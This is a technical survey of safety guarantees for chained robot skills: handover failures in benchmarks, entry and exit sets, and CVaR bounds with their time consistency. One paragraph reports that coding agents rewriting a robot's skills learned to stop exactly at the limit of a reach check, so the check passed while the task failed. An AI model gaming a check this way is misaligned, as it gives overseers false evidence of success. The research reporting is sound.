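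Penalizing collisions in the reward helps only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 8 per collision, and assuming the robot still finishes the delivery, the side passage returns 17 − 0.5 × 8 = 13 and the main corridor just under 12. The manager chooses the corridor only when the penalty exceeds about 10.

The preceding skill can cause the same problem. A corridor skill rewarded for speed may learn to cut the last corner and stop at an angle, which still meets its stopping rule because the rule only requires it to reach a door. If the system learns its stopping rules, as in the option-critic architecture, the doorway skill's start states can also drift after a team has tested that skill.

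*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a case from a simulated kitchen in which coding agents rewrote a robot's skills over 123 rounds, and a separate program checked whether each skill had done its part. For much of that time, the program counted an object as within reach if it lay inside a sphere around the base of the arm. The agents' approach skill ended up parking the robot exactly at this limit, and hundreds of recorded successes lie within a millimetre of the sphere's radius. The approach skill passed its own check but left the robot where the grasp skill could not reach the object. Wang does not regard this as reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agents did what the check required.

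### Skills that work alone and fail in sequence

The best measurements of this effect come from robot manipulation. They show how much a skill's success rate can change with its start states, but they don't measure safety violations. A robot that stalls in front of an open drawer, for example, fails its task without hurting anyone.

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of three skills in BOSS-44, a simulated benchmark of 44 household tasks. One chain opens a drawer, places a bowl on a plate and places the bowl in a cabinet. Each skill is a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations of one task. Between skills, the simulator returns the robot arm to its home position, but drawers and objects stay as the previous skill left them.

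Their main results cover ten chains built from 13 different skills. When started from their own training start states, these skills succeed 79% of the time on average, ranging from 35% to 100%. In the chains, the first skill succeeded in 88.5% of runs, both of the first two in 34.3%, and all three in 7.6%. So the second skill succeeded in only 39% of the runs that reached it, and the third in 22%.

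If each skill succeeded independently at the average rate, a chain would succeed with probability 0.79³, or 49%. This comparison is rough because the chains do not use the 13 skills equally often, but that probably does not explain a sixfold difference.

Wagh and colleagues selected these ten chains from a set of 20 because the skills completed at most 30% of runs in each. Average success over all 20 chains is 28.6%, which implies about 50% for the other ten. For the full benchmark, they cite the paper that introduced it, which reports an average relative drop in success of 45% over one handover and 51% over two. The loss is therefore common in this benchmark, but a fall to 7.6% is not typical.

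To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues ran a smaller test on the same ten chains. Whenever a monitor detected that the robot had stalled, they used the simulator to reset part of the scene to how it was in the skill's training, then let the skill continue.

| What they put back | Success over all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| The arm | 13.2% |
| The arm and the drawers | 21.2% |
| The arm and the secondary objects | 26.8% |
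| Everything | 51.8% |

Secondary objects are things that an earlier skill moved and the next skill does not handle. The robot was nearly where it should have been, and the object it had to handle was usually within about 1 cm of its normal place, so the failures came from the rest of the scene. Success stayed below 27% unless both the drawers and the secondary objects were back in place, so displacing either was enough to cause most of the drop in success. For a parcel robot, a start set described only by the robot's position and angle at the door could miss a trolley parked beside it.

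With everything put back, success is close to the 49% expected if the skills succeeded or failed independently. This suggests that accumulated risk alone lowers the success of these chains from 100% to about half, and that the changed start states account for most of the remaining fall to 7.6%. This split is approximate because a reset also gives the skill another attempt. But extra attempts with only the arm returned home raised success from 7.6% to just 12.9%.

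A manager that responds to failure by calling the same skill again would gain little, because the failures repeated. In one test, a single attempt from a normal start succeeded 35% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts always succeeded. From the states that earlier skills had left behind, all eight failed. Wagh and colleagues also trained a diffusion policy, a different kind of network, on the same demonstrations. It succeeded in up to 70% of runs from normal starts and in none from the states left by earlier skills.

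Losses between tasks can be much smaller. *Long-VLA* (2025) tests a single robot policy on sequences of five tasks in CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. The policy completed the first task in 93.3% of sequences and all five in 51.1%. If it had succeeded at every task 93.3% of the time, it would have completed all five in about 71% of sequences. Its success rate on the tasks it reached fell gradually from 93.3% on the first to 84% on the fifth, which is consistent with each task leaving the scene a little further from what the policy had seen in training.

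### Training each skill where the last one stops

One remedy is to train each skill from the states in which the previous skill ends. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) did this in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it. They trained the reaching skill first, ran it 500 times and saved the simulator's complete state after each success. They then trained the grasping skill from states drawn at random from this collection, and did the same for lifting.

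They trained 15 versions of the chain and ran each 30 times. Of the 450 runs, 20 failed while reaching, 38 while grasping and 6 while lifting. The success rates, each counted only over the runs that reached the skill, multiply to the success rate of the chain:

$$0.956\times 0.912\times 0.985\approx 0.858.$$

This equality is the chain rule applied to counts, so it holds by definition. It also holds for the BOSS-44 figures (0.885 × 0.39 × 0.22 is about 0.076). The evidence for good handovers is that these rates are close to those the skills achieve when tested separately.

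| Skill | Tested separately | Within the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Grasp | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Lift | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The skills' separate success rates multiply to 90.7%, about five points above the chain's actual success rate. Some of this gap comes from differences between the two tests rather than from the handovers, because reaching is the first skill and its rate is still 2.2 points lower in the chain.

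In BOSS-44, each skill starts from a fresh scene when tested alone, but from a scene that other skills have disturbed when used in a chain. Nouri and colleagues start the grasping and lifting skills from the end states of the preceding skill both alone and in a chain, so their separate test averages over the starting states that occur in the chain. Their task is also simpler, with one cube, no drawers and a fixed order of skills.

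Training on handover states does not always work this well. Wagh and colleagues continued training their skills on 581 demonstrations from states near the handovers, and the success rate over the three skills rose from 7.6% to 11.4%. With about 6,000 demonstrations, it was 11.7%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. The demonstrations came from states the robot reached after an attempt to repair the scene, so they may not have covered the most damaging starts. Wagh and colleagues leave open whether a wider range of start states would help.

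Even when it works, the result is still an average-start limit, which holds for the distribution of end states that one predecessor produces. A different predecessor may leave the robot in new states, and a library of five skills has up to 25 ordered pairs of predecessor and successor. Nouri and colleagues reused their three skills, without retraining them, in a task where the robot stacks the cube on another. They kept the cube's starting positions within the range used to train the lifting skill, and the three skills completed their part in 85.6% of runs (with some retries allowed). They still had to train a new skill for placing the cube, starting from the states in which lifting ended.

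### Which skill gets the blame

A bad handover also distorts the records that engineers use to set and check limits. Suppose delivery logs show that the doorway skill fails in 10% of its calls. If it fails 0.1% of the time from square starts and 50% of the time from angled ones, about a fifth of the calls must have started at an angle. An engineer who looks only at the logs would probably retrain the doorway skill. Making the corridor skill stop squarely in front of the door would reduce the failure rate to 0.1% without changing the doorway skill.

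Wang reports this kind of misdirected repair. The robot never completed the main task, which was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge and took about fifteen steps. Software judged each step, and coding agents tried to fix the skill responsible for each failure. If the arm stopped short of an object, the record correctly showed that the gripper had made no contact, but the agents then tried to improve the grasp when the fault lay in the movement before it. In other cases the arm could not reach its target because the robot had parked in the wrong place two steps earlier. Some of these repairs went on for many rounds.

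Wang proposes judging each step by what it could have achieved from where it started. For instance, before attributing a failure to a movement, the software can try to reach the target itself. If that attempt also fails, the step that positioned the robot is at fault. Wang did not test this proposal in a controlled experiment, and the evidence comes from one long run of one system.

The same run shows how little data full trials give about later skills. If n runs begin at the first step and a fraction π of them reach a later step, only nπ runs provide data on that step. More than half of the fridge runs failed at the first step, and almost none got past the fourth. Wang suggests starting some tests further along the task. The saved simulator states of Nouri and colleagues are one way to do this, with the advantage that an earlier skill actually produced them.

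### Fixing where skills start and end

An every-start limit removes the dependence on the training mix, but someone must still ensure that each skill begins in a state the limit covers. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, do this by specifying both ends of a skill. Besides its start set $I_\omega$, which they call an entry set, each skill ω has an exit set $F_\omega$ in which it must finish and a time limit $T_\omega$. Its requirement is a minimum success probability $p_\omega$ that holds from every entry state:

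$$\mathbb{P}(\text{reach } F_\omega \text{ within } T_\omega \text{ steps}\mid \text{start in } s)\;\ge\;p_\omega\quad\text{for every } s\in I_\omega.$$

For any two skills, the exit set of the first must also lie either entirely inside the entry set of the second or entirely outside it. So when a skill ends successfully, the manager may call the same skills next wherever the robot is in the exit set.

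Neary and colleagues then build a small model of the manager's problem. It merges all states that allow the same skills into one state, and adds a goal state and a failure state. Calling skill ω leads to the state that contains its exit set with probability $p_\omega$, and to the failure state with probability 1 − $p_\omega$. They prove that the real system's probability of reaching its goal is at least as high as the model's, for any manager whose choices depend only on the model's states.

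The proof applies the chain-rule argument for violations to every kind of failure, which shows that each successful sequence of skills is at least as likely in the real environment as in the model. Different sequences cannot happen in the same run, so their probabilities add, and the total probability of reaching the goal is also at least as high in the real environment as in the model.

If a violation always counts as failure, a guarantee of 95% success also caps the probability of a violation at 5%. (It does not limit how large or how variable the losses are.)

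For the parcel robot, the designer could restrict the doorway skill's entry set to positions within 10 degrees of straight on. If the corridor skill then stops at a sharp angle, it has missed its exit set, and the failure counts against that skill. If the corridor skill reaches its exit set with probability at least 99%, and the doorway skill then succeeds with probability at least 99.9%, both succeed with probability at least 98.9%.

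Neary and colleagues can also start from a required success probability for the whole task and search for the minimum probabilities $p_\omega$ with the smallest sum for which some manager meets it. The unknowns include x(s, ω), the expected number of times the manager calls skill ω in model state s. The main constraints require calls out of a state to match arrivals into it, and the total probability of arriving at the goal to be at least, for example, 0.95. These constraints multiply x by $p_\omega$, so the problem is harder than a linear program, but a standard solver can find the best solution for small models. Like the risk allocation of Ono and Williams, this method divides a limit on the whole run into shares, but it also determines the route.

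If training cannot bring a skill up to its requirement, the method revises the requirements. After each round of training, it estimates the skill's success rate. Once a skill has used up its training budget, the method treats the latest estimate as the highest success rate that skill can reach and solves the problem again. The new solution may require higher success rates from other skills or use a different route.

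### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth with 12 skills, each of which crosses part of it. The whole system needed at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the run in failure. In the grid version, each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different action.

The method first chose the shortest route, which runs through the lava rooms and needs four skills. The skill for the upper lava room had to succeed 97% of the time, but after 500,000 training steps it succeeded only 88% of the time. The method then switched to a longer route without lava and trained five other skills, each of which had to succeed about 99% of the time. Five skills at 99% give a guarantee of 95.1% for the whole route. The system met the 95% requirement by about 1.4 million training steps in all ten repetitions.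 A single policy trained on the whole task took about 30 million steps, although Neary and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because their method starts with knowledge of the entry and exit sets.

In an extended version of the work, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the robot's exact position with camera images of its surroundings. The skill for the upper lava room succeeded 94% of the time. The model predicted 91% for the whole route, and the method again switched to the route without lava. They also reused trained skills in new labyrinths. In one, before the system had taken any steps there, the method correctly predicted that it would meet its requirement. A team that certifies skills for managers written later would want this kind of prediction.

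### Exit sets that miss the next entry set

The guarantee fails if a skill can count as successful and still leave the robot outside the next skill's entry set. This happened in BOSS-44. A skill that places a bowl on a plate succeeds once the bowl is there, whether or not a drawer is open. If the next skill has only started with the drawer closed, its success rate does not measure how well it works with the drawer open. The designer can narrow the first skill's exit set to scenes with the drawer closed, which will lower its success rate, or widen the second skill's entry set and train it with the drawer both open and closed.

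The parcel robot's library would also need changes. Its corridor skill stops at a door, a lift or a desk, so its exit set overlaps the doorway skill's entry set without lying inside it. Neary and colleagues' condition rules this out, so the designer would have to replace the corridor skill with three skills, one for each destination.

Another option is to add a skill that repairs the scene between two others. Wagh and colleagues trained one to return drawers to their usual position. Together with the extra training near handovers, it raised success over the ten chains from 7.6% to 26.5%. But repair is possible only when the change to the scene was a side effect. When the next skill operates the drawer, returning it to its usual position can undo that skill's work, and in one chain the repair skill lowered success from 32% to 21%. A parcel robot has the same problem if repair closes a door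 that one skill opened for the next to drive through.

Entry sets are also useful only if the robot can tell whether it is in one. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops a skill as soon as it reaches its exit set, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. On a real robot arm with one external camera, Wagh and colleagues' monitor detected half of the failures and raised false alarms in 26% of the other cases, which they could not distinguish from chance. Their monitor checks for a lack of progress rather than a bad start state, but monitoring entry states would face similar problems. For example, a failed grasp may be invisible from outside the gripper.

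### Estimating the worst start

The other assumption is that $p_\omega$ is a lower limit on the skill's success probability over all entry states. In the labyrinth experiments, Neary and colleagues estimated it as the average success rate over 300 runs of each skill from randomly chosen entry states. For the doorway skill with both kinds of start in its entry set, the same procedure would give about 99.4%, while the success probability from the worst entry state is 50%. Using 0.994 in the model would therefore produce a confident prediction that isn't guaranteed to hold.

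Neary and colleagues say that these estimates are rough, especially in a version of the labyrinth where a ball rolls freely and each skill has infinitely many entry states. They argue that the estimates are good enough for high-level decisions, and their results support this, since predicted success rates closely matched measured ones. However, averages would also produce a close match. If the estimates were true lower limits, measured success would usually be higher than predicted, unless the skills did equally well from every entry state. The small entry sets probably helped. In the rolling-ball version, each covers positions within half a metre of a point and speeds up to half a metre per second.

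A sound estimate needs far more testing. Suppose a skill has 100 entry states, and a team wants to be 95% confident that its failure probability is at most 1% from all of them. If the team divides the 5% error equally among the states, it needs 757 runs without a failure from each, or about 76,000 in total. Continuous entry sets require a further assumption, such as that the failure probability changes only slowly between neighbouring states. This may not be true near a door frame, where a few centimetres determine whether the robot hits it. Searching for bad entry states can uncover problems sooner than random sampling, but finding none does not establish a limit on the failure probability.

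Using the true worst case can also make the model too pessimistic. If the doorway skill's entry set includes the side passage, its minimum success probability is 50%, and the model applies this figure to every doorway on every route. The designer can avoid this by splitting the skill in two, with one entry set for square starts and another for angled ones. The model then has one doorway skill at 99.9% and another at 50%, and it can be used to plan around the side passage as it was for the lava, provided that the corridor skills have separate exit sets for the two approaches.

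## What CVaR limits on single skills imply for the total loss

The CVaR of a total loss is never more than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, which makes CVaR an attractive limit for individual skills. But this rule requires each skill's CVaR to be computed over whole runs from the first state. Testing a skill from its own start states gives a different CVaR, and the sum of those values may not bound the CVaR of the total loss.

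### Adding up CVaRs over whole runs

Let $L_i$ be the loss in skill call $i$, defined over all runs from the initial state, with $L_i = 0$ in runs that end before call $i$. The total loss is $L = \sum_i L_i$.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, state them for costs:

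- Monotonicity: a cost that is at least as high in every outcome is at least as risky.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of €5 adds €5 to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Convexity: the risk of a weighted average of two costs is at most the same weighted average of their risks.

CVaR has all four. By convexity, the risk of (X + Y)/2 is at most half the risk of X plus half the risk of Y, and doubling both sides shows that the risk of X + Y is at most the sum of the two risks. This is subadditivity. Applied to n calls, it gives

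$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L_i).$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation form gives a direct proof that the CVaR of X + Y is at most the sum of the CVaRs of X and Y. Let $\nu_X$ and $\nu_Y$ be the minimising values for X and Y. The excess of X + Y over $\nu_X+\nu_Y$ is at most the excess of X over $\nu_X$ plus the excess of Y over $\nu_Y$. So at $\nu_X+\nu_Y$, the expression for the total is at most the sum of the two CVaRs. The CVaR of the total is the minimum of this expression, so it can't exceed that sum either. The proof holds whether or not the losses are independent.

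Petrik and Ghavamzadeh warn that the conditional-mean formula for CVaR is not coherent for discrete losses. Bounding the total's CVaR by the sum of the skills' CVaRs therefore requires the minimisation form. Suppose two independent skills each lose €10 with probability 9%, and ε = 10%. The conditional-mean formula gives €0.90 for each skill but €10.47 for their total, which exceeds the sum of €1.80. The minimisation form gives €9 for each skill and €10.81 for the total, which is within the sum of €18.

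### When the sum is close to the true total

Now suppose each call independently loses €10 with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing. With ε = 10%, the CVaR of one call is 0.01 × 10/0.1 = €1.

In a run of ten calls, the chance of any loss is 9.6%, so the worst 10% of runs include every run with a loss. The mean total loss is €1, and dividing it by 0.1 gives a CVaR of €10, the same as the sum of the CVaRs of the individual calls. In a run of a hundred calls, the chance of a loss is 63%, so most runs with a loss are not among the worst 10%. The worst 10% consist of the 7.9% of runs with at least three losses and 2.1% with exactly two. Their average loss is about €30, while the sum of the individual CVaRs is €100.

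| Calls | Mean total | CVaR if independent | CVaR if all losses coincide | Sum of CVaRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €1 | €10.0 | €10 | €10 |
| 30 | €3 | €14.0 | €30 | €30 |
| 100 | €10 | €30.2 | €100 | €100 |

For independent losses, the gap between the CVaR of the total loss and the sum of the per-call CVaRs keeps widening as the number of calls grows. For 10,000 calls, the total loss has a mean of €1,000 and a CVaR of a little under €1,200, but the per-call CVaRs add up to €10,000.

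In the fourth column, all the losses fall in the same 1% of runs, as with the smeared camera. A hundred calls lose €1,000 in those runs, and the CVaR of the total equals the sum of the individual CVaRs. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, call losses that rise and fall together comonotone, and the CVaRs of such losses always add exactly. More generally, CVaRs add exactly if a single set of worst runs contains the worst runs for every call. They therefore also add exactly for ten independent calls, where the worst 10% of runs include all the losses.

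### Why a limit from each start state is not enough

The CVaR of $L_i$ over whole runs depends on the manager, so in advance a team can only certify a limit that holds from each permitted start state $s$, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L_i\mid s)\le c$.

A limit on expected loss that holds from every start state also holds over any mixture of start states. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that CVaR does not average in this way.

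Suppose the first skill ends in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and loses nothing. From s₁, the next skill always loses €1. From s₂, it loses €10 with probability 1%. At ε = 10%, its CVaR is €1 from either state, so it meets an every-start limit of c = €1. Seen from the start of the run, it loses €10 with probability 0.5% and €1 with probability 50%. The worst 10% of runs are the 0.5% that lose €10 and another 9.5% that lose €1, so the CVaR is

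$$\frac{0.005\times 10+0.095\times 1}{0.1}=1.45.$$

The limit caps the average loss over the worst 10% of runs from each state. But the worst 10% of all runs include 19% of the runs through s₁ and only 1% of those through s₂. At a tail fraction of 1%, the CVaR from s₂ is €10, ten times the limit. The limit allows this because it applies only at a tail fraction of 10%.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the exact relation, which they trace to earlier work by Pflug and Pichler. Rewritten for losses, it is

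$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\max_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon\zeta_s/p_s}(L\mid s),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of start state s and $\zeta_s$ is its share of the worst runs. The shares add up to 1, and none can exceed $p_s/\varepsilon$. In the example they are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives the tail fractions of 19% and 1% and a total of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45.

Iancu and colleagues give a similar example at ε = 50%. Two intermediate states are equally likely, one with a 20% chance of losing 1 and the other with a 60% chance of losing 0.4. The CVaR is 0.4 from either state and 0.44 from the start of the trajectory. (The probabilities in their printed example add up to 1.1, but changing the 0.5 to 0.4 reproduces both figures.) They also prove that the average of the CVaRs from the intermediate states, weighted by how often each state occurs, is never more than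 the CVaR from the start. So a team that averages the CVaRs it measures from each state will tend to underestimate the risk, even if it weights the states correctly.

### How large the excess can be

If losses are never negative, an every-start limit of c still keeps the CVaR of one call, measured from the start of the run, at or below (2 − ε)c. The derivation below does not come from a published paper, though a theorem by Iancu and colleagues leads to the same factor.

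**Step 1: write CVaR as a reweighted mean.** Tamar and colleagues use the dual form of CVaR, which gives each outcome a weight ξ:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi L]\;:\;0\le\xi\le 1/\varepsilon,\;\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1\big\}.$$

The maximum puts a weight of 1/ε on the worst fraction ε of outcomes and zero on the rest, so it equals the mean of those worst outcomes.

**Step 2: group the runs by start state.** Let $w_s$ be the average weight of the runs in which the skill starts in s. Then

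$$\mathbb{E}[\xi L]=\sum_s p_s\,\mathbb{E}[\xi L\mid s],\qquad \sum_s p_s w_s=1.$$

Runs in which the call never happens form one more group, with a loss of zero.

**Step 3 bounds each group by c·max(1, $w_s$).** If $w_s$ is at most 1, we can raise the weights in the group until they average 1, keeping each at or below 1/ε. Because losses are never negative, this cannot reduce E[ξL | s]. The new weights satisfy the conditions in step 1, so the reweighted mean is at most the CVaR from s, which is at most c. If $w_s$ is above 1, we can divide the weights by $w_s$. They then average 1 and are still at most 1/ε, so the reweighted mean is at most c. Multiplying by $w_s$ again shows that E[ξL | s] is at most $w_s c$.

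**Step 4: add up the groups.** This gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le c\sum_s p_s\max(1,w_s)=c\Big(1+\sum_s p_s(w_s-1)^+\Big).$$

The $w_s$ average 1 and none exceeds 1/ε. The last sum is therefore largest when $w_s$ equals 1/ε in states with total probability ε and zero in all others. The sum is then ε(1/ε − 1) = 1 − ε, so the CVaR is at most (2 − ε)c.

In the two-state example, the average weights are 1.9 and 0.1, and step 4 gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, the exact value. The excess thus depends on how much the start states in the worst runs differ from those in all runs.

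Subadditivity extends the bound to a run of at most n calls:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le n(2-\varepsilon)c.$$

For ten calls with a limit of €26 each at ε = 5%, the bound is 10 × 1.95 × 26 = €507, compared with €260 from adding the limits. If every run begins in the same state, the first call has no mixture of start states, so it contributes only c = €26 and the bound falls to about €482.

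No smaller factor works in general. Suppose the skill starts in s₁ 10% of the time and always loses €1 there. The other 90% of the time, it starts in s₂, where it loses €1,000 with probability 0.01% and nothing otherwise. The CVaR at ε = 10% is €1 from either state, but just under €1.90 before the starting state is known. The CVaR of the total loss over many calls can also approach its bound if the first skill takes the robot to one of two parts of a building and all the later skills behave like this one.

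The excess is often much smaller. If the robot stays in s₁ or s₂ of the original example for nine calls, with independent losses in s₂, the CVaR of the total loss is €9.61. Adding the limits gives €9, which is slightly too low.

Iancu and colleagues give a general formula for the smallest factor by which one risk measure must be multiplied to be at least as large as another, for non-negative losses in a two-stage problem. If we take the worst state in the first stage and CVaR in the second, each state's term in the formula is at most max($p_s$, $p_s w_s$), and the terms add up to at most 2 − ε, as in step 4. Computing such factors is NP-hard for arbitrary risk measures, but the CVaR case can be worked out by hand.

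### Testing skills at a smaller tail fraction

A team can shrink the excess by testing each skill further into its tail than the operator needs for the whole run. Suppose the every-start limit c applies at a tail fraction γ smaller than ε. Step 3 then works with γ/ε in place of 1, and the bound for each call becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L_i)\le\Big(1+\frac{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\Big)c.$$

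With ε = 10% and γ = 1%, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.09. The skill from the two-state example would not meet a €1 limit at this tail fraction, because its CVaR from s₂ is €10. However, estimating the CVaR takes about ten times as many test runs as at 10%, because only ten of every 1,000 runs from one start state are in the worst 1%.

Removing the excess altogether requires a cap on the largest possible loss. Iancu and colleagues find that, in a two-stage problem, a backward calculation that never underestimates the CVaR must use the worst case in every intermediate state whose probability is at most 1 − ε. For ε = 10%, this includes every state that occurs in at most 90% of runs. The worst case is needed because runs with the large loss in s₂ can be among the worst 10% of all runs, however rare they are.

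Alternatively, the team can publish the skill's CVaR from each start state at many tail fractions. An operator who knows how often each start state occurs can then use the relation from Hau and colleagues to calculate the exact CVaR of a call. They warn against letting a planner choose actions by the same calculation, because they prove that this may not lead to the best policy, however fine the grid of tail fractions. Several published algorithms plan this way and assume that a fine enough grid is sufficient. The calculation can use a different action in the same state for each division of the tail, but a real policy must use one action for all of them, so the calculated risk can be lower than any policy can achieve. The relation remains valid when the manager and skills are already fixed.

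### Gains that offset losses

Step 3 fails if a skill can earn money as well as lose it. If the skill instead loses €910 from s₂ with probability 1% and earns €100 otherwise, its CVaR from s₂ is (0.01 × 910 − 0.09 × 100)/0.1 = €1, which still meets the limit. Measured from the start of the run, the CVaR is €46.45, because the worst 10% of runs include the €910 losses but none of the gains. With larger gains, the skill could have even larger losses and still meet the limit. Iancu and colleagues prove that no multiple of one risk measure can bound a different one if losses may have either sign.

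A bound is still possible when losses have a known lower limit. If no skill ever earns more than b, adding b to every loss makes all losses non-negative, and subtracting it again at the end gives a bound of (2 − ε)c + (1 − ε)b for each call. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe a driver who takes a safety exam before buying insurance. At ε = 2/3, the CVaR of the driver's loss is $7.50 after either exam result and $10 before the exam. The largest possible gain is $5, so c = $7.50 and b = $5, which gives a bound of $11.67.

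For a robot, it is simpler to count harm separately from reward. If the robot's loss is its negative return, a skill can meet its limit by collecting enough reward on ordinary runs to offset its collisions. When gains can offset losses, a large loss partway through also may not show in the final total. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) includes monitoring at intermediate times among the new issues that arise when risk extends over several periods.

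### Average-start limits and changes of manager

An average-start limit does not support the bound (2 − ε)c, because step 3 needs the limit to hold in every group. The doorway skill, for example, collides in 0.1% of straight approaches and 50% of angled ones, at €100 per collision. With 1% of training starts at an angle, its CVaR over all training runs is about €12 at ε = 5%. If a new manager starts 3% of calls at an angle, the CVaR rises to about €32, and at 10% it reaches €100, the full cost of a collision.

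*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using another that differs from it by a limited amount. Let d be the largest difference between their cumulative probabilities and b the largest possible loss. The bound assigns the loss b to a fraction d of the outcomes, and fills the rest of the tail from the known distribution at the smaller tail fraction ε − d:

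$$\frac{d\,b+(\varepsilon-d)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon-d}(L_{\text{train}})}{\varepsilon}.$$

When the share of angled starts rises from 1% to 3%, d is about one percentage point and the bound is €32, which is exact in this case. Once d reaches ε, the bound is b. A change to only 5% of outcomes therefore makes a certified 5% CVaR useless, unless the team knows which outcomes have changed.

### Runs of uncertain length

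In the bound n(2 − ε)c, n is the largest number of calls. It can't be replaced with the mean number of calls, E[N], because the longest runs may also be the worst. Suppose 10% of deliveries take 50 calls, the rest take 10, and every call loses exactly c. The mean is 14 calls, so at ε = 10% the bound would be 14 × 1.9c = 26.6c, but the worst 10% of deliveries lose 50c each.

The mean also gives a valid but looser bound. A mean never exceeds the CVaR, so each call has an expected loss of at most c, and the expected total is at most c·E[N]. For non-negative losses, the CVaR is at most the mean divided by ε, so the CVaR of the total is at most c·E[N]/ε. For these deliveries, that is 140c, compared with 95c from the maximum of 50 calls.

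Discounting gives a finite bound even if the manager keeps calling skills forever, because each call lasts at least one time step and the loss in call i is multiplied by at most $\gamma^{i-1}$, where γ is now the discount factor. The total is then at most (2 − ε)c/(1 − γ), or 190c for γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%. But this bounds only the discounted loss, and a collision in the 500th call is as bad for the operator as one in the first.

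### Harm that no single skill causes

All these bounds assume that the harm of a run is at most the sum of its skills' losses. If losses are non-negative, this assumption also holds when the harm is the largest single loss, as in Shabadi and Alur's drone example. The bounds fail when small events combine to cause more harm than the sum of their losses.

Suppose a parcel survives one knock but breaks at the second, at a cost of €1,000, and each skill call has a 1% chance of knocking it. A single call can't break a fresh parcel, so the skill has a CVaR of zero when tested that way. Over ten calls, the parcel breaks with probability 0.43%, and the CVaR of the damage at ε = 10% is about €43. An every-start limit would catch this if the start state recorded earlier knocks and the team tested the skill on parcels already knocked once. For those parcels, the next knock costs €1,000, and the skill's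 CVaR is €100.

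## Time consistency of risk measures across skills

A skill's CVaR can be higher when measured from the start of a run than from the state in which the skill begins, so one plan can look safer than another at every later point in the run but riskier at the start. Computing risk backwards, from the last skill to the first, removes this conflict, and the skills' limits then sum to a bound on the run's risk. However, risk computed this way can be far from the CVaR of the total loss.

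### A choice that reverses

In the two-state example, the first skill ends in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the next skill always loses €1 if it starts in s₁. Suppose the manager can now choose between two skills in s₂. The risky skill loses €10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, as before. The safe skill loses €1.20 every time.

| CVaR at ε = 10% | Risky skill in s₂ | Safe skill in s₂ |
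|---|---|---|
| From s₁ | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| From s₂ | €1.00 | €1.20 |
| From the start | €1.45 | €1.20 |

An operator who plans the whole run in advance to minimise CVaR picks the safe skill for s₂, but a robot that recomputes CVaR on reaching s₂ picks the risky one and so carries out the plan the operator rejected.

Both calculations are correct. Among runs that start in s₂, the worst 10% contain nine harmless runs for every run that loses €10, which lowers the average loss. Among all runs, the €1 losses in s₁ replace those harmless runs in the tail, which raises the average.

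*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) defines the property that rules out such reversals, following a framework that Andrzej Ruszczyński published in 2010. A conditional risk measure gives the risk of all the losses still to come, using only the information available at a given time. Consider a family of these measures, one for each decision time. Suppose two plans have the same losses up to some later time, and the first is no riskier than the second in every state the run can have reached by then. The family is time-consistent if, for every such pair of plans, the first is also no riskier now.

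A manager's decision times are the boundaries between skills. CVaR fails the condition at the first boundary in the table because the risky plan is no riskier than the other plan when measured from either state there, but is riskier when measured from the start.

The reversal can also go the other way. Iancu and colleagues give an example with two tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is either 40% or 60%. They measure risk as the higher of the expected losses under these two chances. A plan loses 100 if the tosses differ. Its risk is 60 after either result of the first toss, but only 48 before it, because the chance of heads is the same for both tosses and they therefore differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A certain loss of 50 is therefore less risky than the plan after either result, but riskier before the first toss.

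### Computing risk backwards

Nested risk is time-consistent by construction. Let ρ be a risk measure for a single stage, such as CVaR, and let s′ be the state in which call i ends. Starting from $R_{n+1}=0$, the calculation goes backwards through the calls:

$$R_i(s)=\rho\big(L_i+R_{i+1}(s')\,\big|\,s\big).$$

The nested risk of the whole run is $R_1$ at the initial state. If ρ is monotone, lowering the later risk in some states cannot raise the earlier risk, so no reversal can occur. Iancu and colleagues also cite a converse result that every time-consistent measure of the total loss has this nested form, although the one-stage measure may differ between states and times.

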